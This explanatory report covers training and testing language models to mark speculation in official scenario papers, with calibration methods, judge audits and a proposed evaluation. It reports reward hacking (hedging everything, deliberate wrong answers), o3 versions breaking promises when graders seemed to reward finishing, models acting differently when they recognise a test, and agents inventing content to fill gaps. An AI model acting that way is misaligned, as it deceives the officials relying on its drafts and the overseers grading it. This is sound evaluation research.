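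Reward models, which predict the answers people would prefer, may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that training on human preferences "rewards confident responses regardless of correctness". The measurements supporting this are mostly indirect. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. This comparison can't show that the reward model caused the change by favoring confident answers. But a tiny share of training examples was enough to teach reward models to favor lists, and they could presumably learn to favor confident wording as easily.

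### Turning disagreement into hedges

A model that is unsure of an answer will often give different answers when someone asks again. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use this to teach hedging without anyone having to know the right answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works like this:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
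2. For each answer, a program works out what share of the other nine do not contradict it.
3. A fixed table turns that share into a hedge. For example, 55–70% becomes "likely" and 80–90% becomes "very likely".
4. A second model works the hedge into the answer.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers, which means training it further on those examples.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year the ministry's last gas interruption happened. One answer is "2009", and six of the other nine (67%) agree with it, so 2009 is described as likely in the training example. After training on enough such examples, the model can write a suitable hedge without first answering ten times.

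Eikema and colleagues scored how well hedges matched the agreement among the model's own answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relationship. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 after. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised its score only to 0.58. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the examples took 15 hours and training took about two and a half, on a single graphics processor.

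However, agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right, and Eikema and colleagues say that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

The bottom rows of the table can also mislead readers, because they turn agreement of 10% or less into "impossible". More than half of the trained model's hedges on the main test were "impossible" or "almost impossible". One answer read, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A reader would take this as evidence against Elsley, when the model only lacked information about who directed the film. In a ministry paper, "it is almost impossible that the plants will reopen" would be a strong forecast with no evidence behind it. The method worked equally well with a different set of hedges, so a developer could probably replace the bottom rows with "we have no evidence on this".

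### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

When a test has right answers, reinforcement learning can use them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

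correct − (q − correct)²

where the second term is the Brier score. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and the same answer with a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.09. Ordinary marking gives both of them 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns most by stating q = p, and its average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

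The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, lacks this property. Under it, a model that writes an answer it knows to be wrong and gives it zero confidence scores 0, while an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. The model would therefore learn to write wrong answers on purpose and give them zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

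The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to notice missing evidence, much as a drafting model must. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

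| Training | Right answers, same task | Calibration error, same task | Right answers, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the middle row was wrong 37% of the time on the first task and 46% of the time on the others, and its calibration errors were 0.37 and 0.46. A model with the same error rates would get the same calibration errors if it gave 100% confidence for every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

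Asking this model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on the first task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning. An office that relies on a prompt such as "consider how sure you are" should therefore expect a much smaller improvement than training could deliver.

### Rewarding what a reader learns

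Putting a number after a short answer is still very different from hedging a whole paragraph. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to close this gap in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, using Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They call a text calibrated if it lets its readers make calibrated forecasts, so they score a text by the forecasts readers can make with it.

The researchers trained the model in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one that stated how confident to be in each claim, based on how often the claim had appeared. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these merged paragraphs. In the second stage, a program stood in for the reader. It read a new paragraph from the model and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the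 probability it assigned to the right answer, so 60% gave a reward of −0.5 and 10% gave −2.3. Nonsense with a disclaimer would score poorly because it wouldn't help the program assign a high probability to the right answer.

Human readers of the resulting paragraphs also made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, and the two groups were about equally accurate. The training questions were trivia, but the model also wrote better-calibrated biographies of 500 people, with hedges throughout. This is encouraging for longer documents, although each biography was only a paragraph long. The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew, whereas cabinet members would use their own knowledge.

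### Newer methods

Work from 2026 mostly refines these ideas. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) reward a right answer with 2q − q² and a wrong one with −q², which is Damani and colleagues' formula multiplied out. It worked again, reducing calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and slightly improving accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong one earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is p, the marker pays when

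3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which means when p is below about 57%. A developer can move this threshold. If an unmarked error cost 10 points instead of 2, the marker would pay below 87%, which would suit a cabinet paper better.

The share of the model's wrong answers that contained a factual error and no marker fell from 48.5% before training to 4.3% after. Accuracy across six sets of questions rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of responses that finished with an answer line also rose, from 59% to almost 100%, so some of the accuracy gain may come from learning the format. Flagging a doubt before the end of a sentence is useful for drafting because the model can still look for a source. In one test, the system sent 88% of its wrong answers for a search, compared with 15% before training.

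A ministry that can't train its assistant could use the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which edits a model's answers without changing the model. A program estimates how confident an answer will sound to readers and corrects that estimate using past questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and a model rewrites the answer with them. The "retrieval" in the title refers to this lookup, and the method doesn't search for evidence. Calibration improved by up to 58% on three sets of questions. But the last step is a rewrite, and rewrites often change how certain a claim sounds.

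*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies the task closest to drafting official papers. Its system plans a research report, breaks each section into smaller questions, searches for answers and attaches a confidence score to each claim it scores. The score reflects how well the evidence found so far supports the claim, not the probability that the claim is true. On a test of hard search questions, the system's calibration error was 0.34, only slightly better than the 0.36 of Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the ordinary models tested. Yuan and colleagues consider the usual calibration methods "largely infeasible" for whole reports because a report has no answer key.

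### Scenario claims rarely come true or false

The same difficulty is worse for the ministry's paper. The claim "If gas imports stop for two weeks in January, industry would lose its supply first" can be tested only if imports stop. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years. A single stoppage would settle most of the paper's claims at once, so a model that got them right may just have been lucky.

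Even an interruption might not settle the paper's claims. If the neighbouring countries stop exporting electricity, the paper's assumption fails and its conclusions remain untested. Nobody could confirm that a fertiliser plant had closed for good until years later. If the cabinet reads the paper and buys more gas in December, it changes the conditions the paper described. Nearly every claim would therefore receive no reward based on outcomes, and the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

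Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does not require knowing how events turned out, so a developer could apply it directly to scenarios. But it would probably work worst on speculation. If articles about gas crises often predict that fertiliser plants will close for good, a model may repeat that prediction in ten answers out of ten and then learn to call it certain, even though the agreement among its answers reflects how often writers make the prediction.

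### Three substitutes for an answer key

Developers can score other things instead of the outcome.

| What the reward scores | What the model can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the supplied sources support the claim | Which claims are evidence, inference or speculation | A supported claim can still be false or unlikely. |
| Forecasts of events that do resolve | How high a probability to state | Skill on common events may not carry over to rare ones. |
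| How good readers' own forecasts are after reading the draft | Whether the wording conveys the right level of doubt | It also needs events with known outcomes. |

The first approach suits scenarios best because a grader can score a claim the day the model writes it. A developer can produce examples in bulk by deleting passages, as Damani and colleagues did. When the model has the ministry's review, it should write that the operator cut supplies to industry first in the last interruption. If the developer deletes the passage that says so, the model should stop presenting the claim as evidence. What happened is the same in both cases, so the model can earn the reward only by tracking what its sources contain.

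This depends on a reliable grader. Eikema and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 92% of the time when deciding whether two short answers contradict each other. At that rate, a grader would misjudge one or two claims in a paper with 20. Judging whether a long review supports an inference is presumably harder.

Training on resolved forecasts can teach a model how often the things it calls "likely" happen, which training on sources can't. The ministry could supply thousands of these forecasts, such as forecasts of next week's gas demand or of whether a storage site will reopen on schedule. None of the methods above involved training on future events like these. A model could also become excellent at forecasting weekly demand, because each week resembles the last, but remain poor at forecasts about an import cut, which has few precedents.

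Readers' forecasts test the draft's wording. If the model means 15% and readers think it means 50%, the reward falls even though the number in the draft was right. A developer could use past crises by giving the model only documents from before an interruption, then asking readers of its draft to predict what followed. There have been few such crises, though, and the model may remember from pretraining how they ended.

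For a scenario paper, source support should count most because it applies to every claim. The other two can refine the few claims that have a probability. No one has tested this combination.

### Hedging everything

Training steers a model toward the easiest way to get a high score. If the reward only subtracts points for speculation without a hedge, the easiest way is to hedge everything. For example, if 4 of a paper's 20 claims are speculation, a model that hedges all 20 gets a perfect score. The reward therefore also has to penalize hedging the 16 supported claims. Guo and colleagues did this by giving fewer points for a right answer with a marker, and by subtracting points when the marker appeared more than twice.

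Rewarding calibration alone isn't enough to teach a model to mark speculation. As Band and colleagues point out, a model can look perfectly calibrated by giving every claim the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. If 70% of a model's claims are true, it can write "70%" after each one, but this doesn't help the reader work out which to doubt. The Brier score penalises this. Writing 70% everywhere gives an average penalty of 0.21 per claim. If the model can separate its claims into a half that are 95% likely to be true and a half that are 45% likely, giving those figures instead reduces the average penalty to 0.15.

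Vagueness is harder to penalise, because a grader that counts true claims will tend to score the safer "gas stocks will come under pressure" above "stocks will run out in the second week". In the biography test, one of Band and colleagues' models was more accurate than the model trained for factuality, which they attribute to its less precise claims. A grader for official drafts would also have to check that each claim is specific enough for the cabinet to use.

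### Hedging to please the grader

A model could also learn which hedges the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far models follow what they believe a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents that described a grader who rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy of each on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

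| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues did not test hedging, and their results come from versions without safety training, so applying them to a drafting assistant is an inference.

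However, if a grader gives points for the phrase "neither document covers this", a model might add it without checking the documents, even to a claim that the ministry's review does cover. The grader should therefore check the phrase against the documents instead of counting how often it appears. This helps only where the grader can make that check. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which predicts its grader correctly earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intended, so training can't easily tell them apart. The two models may behave differently when nobody is grading, as is normally the case when an official asks for a draft.

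### From short questions to long papers

Almost all the good results above come from short questions with one answer each. In the data used by Eikema and colleagues, at least 98% of answers contained a single claim. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.03 on the task it was trained on and 0.21 on others, which were also short questions. It also sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. In a long paper, such a model might write on page two that industry would likely lose gas first, then on page nine that households likely would.

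Long papers also make the reward less informative. A single score for a draft with 20 claims doesn't identify which claims lowered it, so training may make the model hedge a little more everywhere. Scoring each claim separately avoids this but takes 20 judgements instead of one, and some of them depend on each other. If the grader decides that the claim about permanent plant closures is speculation, it also has to mark down a confident claim about food prices three pages later that relies on it.

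Developers would need whole documents in which someone has worked out the status of every claim, and the public question sets used in these experiments contain none. A ministry's analysts could create some by labeling the claims in a few dozen archived papers whose sources are still on file. A developer could then turn each paper into many training examples by deleting its sources one at a time.

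## How can an evaluation check whether it does?

A developer who has trained a model to mark speculation needs to know whether the training worked, and a ministry choosing between two assistants needs to know which one marks speculation better. Both need a test that can tell a paper that marks its speculation well from one that merely reads well. Many tests exist for AI-written reports, but most don't measure how well speculation is marked.

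### What report benchmarks measure

DeepResearch Bench is a widely used benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. According to Yuan and colleagues, experts in 22 fields wrote its 100 research tasks. It scores reports on qualities such as comprehensiveness, insight and readability, and checks citations separately. Developers still compete on it. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reports that its own system scored 0.30 points higher than the best of three products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

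A report can score highly for quality despite poor sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited on this benchmark. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. The agent with the highest rate of such addresses, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had one of the benchmark's top quality scores.

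Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 look for errors in 100 reports from each of two agents. GPT-5 found that 25 of the first agent's reports and 80 of the second's used unsupported content to fill gaps where their sources ran out. The agents' quality scores were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.48 respectively. The second agent seemed to invent material to complete a required structure, much as an assistant might invent items to bring a list to ten.

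Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed the field in August and found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the passage cited, and the source's reliability. A real source can still be unreliable, and in one experiment they cite, planting a few passages in a search collection changed a model's answers about 90% of the time. They also point out that factual accuracy scores cover only claims specific enough to check, so a report can score well by making its hardest claims vague or leaving them out.

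The closest existing test is *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which split each answer into statements and checked every statement against every source the answer listed. Depending on the system, 40–80% of citations were accurate. But *DeepTRACE* scored confidence only once per answer, from 1 to 5, and only on debate questions. An answer counted as overconfident if it scored 5 and presented just one side. A single score per answer can't show whether the confident sentences are the unsupported ones. A draft that hedges its storage figures and states permanent plant closures as fact could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

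A better test could borrow parts of some newer benchmarks. *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge decide separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. A source that covers only part of a claim counts as partial support. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) grades whether a financial report's assumptions are specific, justified and stated near the forecasts that depend on them.

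Testing is even rarer in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in investigations that mostly use public information. More than 20 of the studies named invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete intelligence system produced it. Researchers had mostly studied how AI collects and analyses information, and much less how it verifies and reports it.

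### A scorecard from intelligence analysis

An earlier paper, *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021), turned the nine standards in ICD 203, the US directive on analytic standards, into a scorecard for AI systems. The scorecard grades a system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. The standards cover sourcing, uncertainty, distinguishing information from assumptions and judgements, alternatives, relevance, logic, consistency with earlier judgements, accuracy and visuals.

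In Blasch and colleagues' example of a "good" grade for distinguishing, a summarising system states how many reports a summary came from, links to them, and comes with documents that explain the assumptions behind its data and model. Distinguishing is the standard that the energy ministry's paper most needs to meet, but the scorecard gives one grade to a whole system. A system could link every summary to its sources and still state a guess as fact on page four. Blasch and colleagues also demonstrated the scorecard only on hypothetical examples.

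*PADTHAI-MM* (2024) later made it the basis of a method for designing AI tools. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, built two tools, each with one version designed to score high on it and another designed to score low. They analysed results from 146 airport security officers who used the face-matching tool and 23 homeland security analysts who used the text-summary tool to write a short report on a fictional terrorist threat.

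Users generally trusted the high-scoring versions more, although among the analysts only one measure of trust showed a clear difference. Neither group performed significantly better with those versions. The analysts' reports were graded slightly lower with the high-scoring version (2.82 against 3.33), but the group was so small that the gap could easily be chance. More trust without better work is a poor result for a test of marking, because marking is supposed to make readers doubt the right claims.

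### Can a model be the judge?

Checking claims one by one takes a lot of labour. Venkit and colleagues had to check statements against sources about 80,000 times, far more than they could pay people to do, so they used a language model. On samples of 100, the model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for factual support, where 1 would be perfect.

A judge for this purpose also has to ignore tone when it assesses support, and some older models did this poorly. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were right. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers without the added doubt but only 48% with it. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the figure fell only from 95% to 92%. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct.

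Newer judges can have the opposite fault and reward confidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested this by making one of two answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, the judges' verdicts shifted towards that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. One way of prompting cut the shift to 2 points or less, and another raised it to 8–14. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), style affected the verdicts of five judge models far more than the order of the answers did.

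*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) also tests judges on long reports, but its new human ratings cover structure, presentation and bias instead of full fact-checking. A judge could match those ratings well and still prefer the ministry's first draft, which uses "will" six times without qualification, to the careful one.

### A paired audit of four judges

In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether judges notice a changed claim when the text around it changes too. The audit used 80 short passages on different topics, each with one planted edit. Forty edits changed how certain or possible a claim was, 29 how often or how widely it held, and 11 how precise it was. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent".

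Four models compared each altered passage with the original and decided whether it kept the meaning. They did this under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** only the planted phrase was different.
- **Rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B had also reworded every other sentence, while keeping the edited sentence word for word.
- **Checklist:** the judge saw the same rewrite, with an instruction to check facts, qualifications, negation, certainty, frequency, scope and causes. The instruction said that changed certainty was a reason to reject even if the gist matched.

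The judges should always have rejected the planted edit. Each judge also saw two controls: a copy with only a heading added, which it should have accepted, and an outright denial of the passage, which it should have rejected. The table shows how often the judges approved the planted edit.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
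| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewriting raised false approval by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. The checklist lowered false approval by 24 points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek. No judge approved a bare edit and then rejected the same edit inside a rewrite.

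Judges sometimes noticed the change in meaning but approved it anyway. One edit turned "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" into "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit, approved the rewrite while calling the shift "minor", then rejected the same rewrite when it had the checklist. So the checklist may work partly by defining what counts as a change of meaning, not just by making judges read more closely.

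Of the audit's 960 planned calls, 36 gave no usable verdict, and only three of the eight comparisons met Kaliutau's own standards for completeness and controls. Every effect would keep its direction whatever the missing verdicts had been. One model wrote all the rewrites, and a review of 24 of them found a possible further change of meaning in 20. The audit therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite, although the extra changes should have given the judges more reason to reject it.

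Every altered passage contained a planted error, so the results don't show how often judges go wrong on ordinary rewrites. The audit also included no good full rewrites, so it can't show how many the checklist would wrongly reject. GLM's results may reflect this problem, since its acceptance of the harmless headings fell from 95% to 90% with the checklist. Larger models might also do better than these four.

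Even so, anyone who plans to use a model as a judge can easily copy the method by planting known errors in a few dozen drafts and counting how many the judge catches. The ministry's judge would probably have a harder task than these four did, because it would have to compare each claim with a set of documents instead of one short passage.

### A proposed test for official drafts

A test for official drafts could combine the useful parts of these methods. Nobody has run such a test, so the design below is a proposal.

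The evaluation starts with sources whose gaps the testers know. For the gas paper, they could write storage statistics and a review of a past interruption for an invented country, then list what the documents support. Because the country doesn't exist, nothing from the model's training can count as evidence about it. The testers would also make a second set with one passage removed, to see whether the draft stops presenting the missing fact as evidence.

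Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used pairs like this with short questions. Across 14 models, the responses withheld an answer in 97% of cases when it was missing from the document, and were correct in 99% once the researchers restored it. However, the researchers had replaced each missing answer with the word "REDACTED". Gaps in a ministry's files aren't marked like this, and short questions don't require a list of ten items.

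The testers then request a scenario paper under the kinds of pressure that officials apply:

| Pressure | Request without it | Request with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list length | "The consequences that the documents support" | "The ten most likely consequences" |
| Official format | Plain text | The ministry's letterhead and template |
| Demand for certainty | No instruction about caveats | "No caveats" |

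Each pressure can be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the request. Running all eight shows which pressure does the most damage. With 20 topics, each with a complete and an incomplete set of documents, the test needs 20 × 2 × 8 = 320 drafts from each model.

An assistant told "no caveats" may write the page without them and list its guesses in a separate note. Testers should then score only the page, since that is what the cabinet reads, and record the note separately.

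Next, the testers split each draft into claims and label each claim for support and wording. The support label is "well supported", "partly supported" or "unsupported", and an inference counts as well supported if it follows from the documents. The wording label is "stated as fact" or "hedged", and a declared assumption counts as hedged.

Different people should assign the support and wording labels. The people judging support should see the documents and the claim with its hedges removed, so that its tone can't sway them. The people judging wording should see only the draft.

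### Two error rates

The main results are two rates:

unmarked speculation = unsupported claims stated as fact / all unsupported claims

needless hedging = well-supported claims needlessly hedged / all well-supported claims

Suppose a draft has 15 unsupported claims and 25 well-supported ones. It states 6 of the unsupported claims as fact, so its rate of unmarked speculation is 6/15, or 40%. It needlessly hedges 5 of the well-supported claims, so its rate of needless hedging is 5/25, or 20%. A probability that comes from the records, such as the 15% chance that stocks run out, isn't a needless hedge, because it is what the evidence supports. The testers leave partly supported claims out of both rates and report how many there were.

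Using both rates keeps a model from passing by hedging everything, nothing or a random share of its claims:

| How the model hedges | Unmarked speculation | Needless hedging | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Hedges every claim | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hedges no claims | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hedges 30% of claims at random | 70% | 30% | 100% |

If a model hedges a share h of its claims at random, it should leave 1 − h of its unsupported claims unhedged and hedge h of its supported ones, on average. These two rates add up to 100%, so only a lower sum shows that the model can distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. In an earlier experiment, models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If wrong answers can stand in for unsupported claims, the sum for those models is 75% + 11% = 86%.

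The sum treats both errors as equally bad. A ministry that worries more about overstatement can give unmarked speculation more weight, but it should still look at both rates. If a developer uses the same rates as a training reward, the testers need to evaluate the assistant on documents that weren't used in training.

A model could also do well by writing very little and leaving out every doubtful claim. The testers should decide in advance what the cabinet needs to know, such as the chance that stocks run out, and check how much of it the draft covers. They should also count the claims that are too vague to check.

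One draft isn't enough to compare models. If a model states 6 of 15 unsupported claims as fact, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 20% to 64%. With 240 of 600 claims across many drafts, the interval would run from about 36% to 44%, though the real uncertainty would be larger because errors in the same draft tend to be correlated.

### Beyond the first draft

The testers can also check whether the official setting makes the model overstate. They send a matched request with the same documents and question, but in which the official wants rough notes for personal use. The length and the instructions about caveats have to stay the same so that they don't affect the comparison. If unmarked speculation is 25% in the notes and 40% in the official paper, the official setting has added 15 percentage points. The official paper ought to have less unmarked speculation than the notes,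 because the cabinet can't ask the model what it meant.

In a second pass, the model cuts its own paper to a one-page summary and the testers label the claims again. In the example, the first draft hedged 9 of its 15 unsupported claims. If the summary keeps six of those nine and states two of them as fact, it has removed the hedge from a third of the six. The testers should also check whether each speculation still comes with its reason, because a measure of certainty distortion could miss cases where the reason was cut.

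Labels describe a draft's wording, but the ministry cares about what readers come to believe. The testers can show drafts to officials who haven't seen the documents and ask, for each claim, whether there is evidence for it and how likely it is to be true. If most of the officials think the documents show that fertiliser plants will close for good, the draft has failed, even if it contains a hedge. Results from Salehi and colleagues suggest that asking officials whether they trust the draft wouldn't be a substitute for these questions.

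Finally, the testers can compare some claims with what happens, which is the only part of the test that measures calibration. This part needs real documents, because an invented country has no future to check. The paper could include a few forecasts that resolve within weeks, such as the storage level in mid-December, and the testers would give each stated probability a Brier score. They couldn't score claims about an interruption if none occurred. The scores would come too late for a ministry that has to choose an assistant now, and would cover only a small part of a scenario paper.

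### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about whether a report meets analytic standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 practice intelligence reports with a scale based on ICD 203. The raters had two hours of training and discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the scale. Even so, the reliability of a single rater was 0.37, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report. Their raters were humanities graduates and doctoral students, and professional reviewers might agree more often.

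People seem to disagree less on narrower questions. Şenol and colleagues had two people independently sort short answers into four types, including abstentions and hedged answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The two studies used different statistics, but they suggest that people will label single claims more consistently than they grade whole papers. Deciding whether a long review supports an inference will still be harder than spotting a hedge.

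The rule-based program that Şenol and colleagues used for their main results agreed much less well with the human labels, at 0.41, and was especially poor at recognising hedges. In a sample of 560 answers, its estimate of how often models held back was about 14 percentage points too low on average. The error was about 12 points smaller for Claude models than for the others. An error that differs between models could make one assistant look better than another that behaves just as well.

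At least three people should label each claim in a sample of drafts. A model judge can label the remaining drafts if its labels match theirs on the sample and it catches planted errors. The testers should also publish the disputed claims instead of dropping them. Suppose the annotators disagree about whether two of the six claims stated as fact are well supported. The rate of unmarked speculation is 6/15, or 40%, if the two are unsupported, and 4/13, or 31%, if they are well supported. A ministry shouldn't choose one assistant over another because of a difference smaller than those nine percentage points.

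### Models that recognise a test

A model may mark speculation more carefully when it thinks it is being graded. In the experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3, the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted. A model could easily recognise a drafting test that used an invented country, left one conspicuous gap in the documents and applied every pressure at once.

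The testers can measure part of this effect by telling the model in some runs that the request is a test. If unmarked speculation falls from 40% to 15% in those runs, the model can mark its guesses but often doesn't when the request looks routine. If the rate doesn't change, the model may be consistent, or it may have detected the test in the other runs too.

A better remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. The ministry could remove a passage from the sources of archived papers and have officials send the requests through the usual system among their other work. The draft may then include facts about the real country that the model learned in training, a problem that an invented country avoids. Annotators would have to treat such facts as unsupported unless the draft cites a source that the reader can check.

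The ministry could also label a random sample of real drafts and compare their error rates with those of the test drafts. This takes longer, because nobody has listed in advance what the sources support. But 30 drafts with 15 unsupported claims each would give 450 claims, and that should be enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. If real drafts contain that much more unmarked speculation than test drafts, the ministry should rely on the real drafts' figure, whether or not the model recognised the test.
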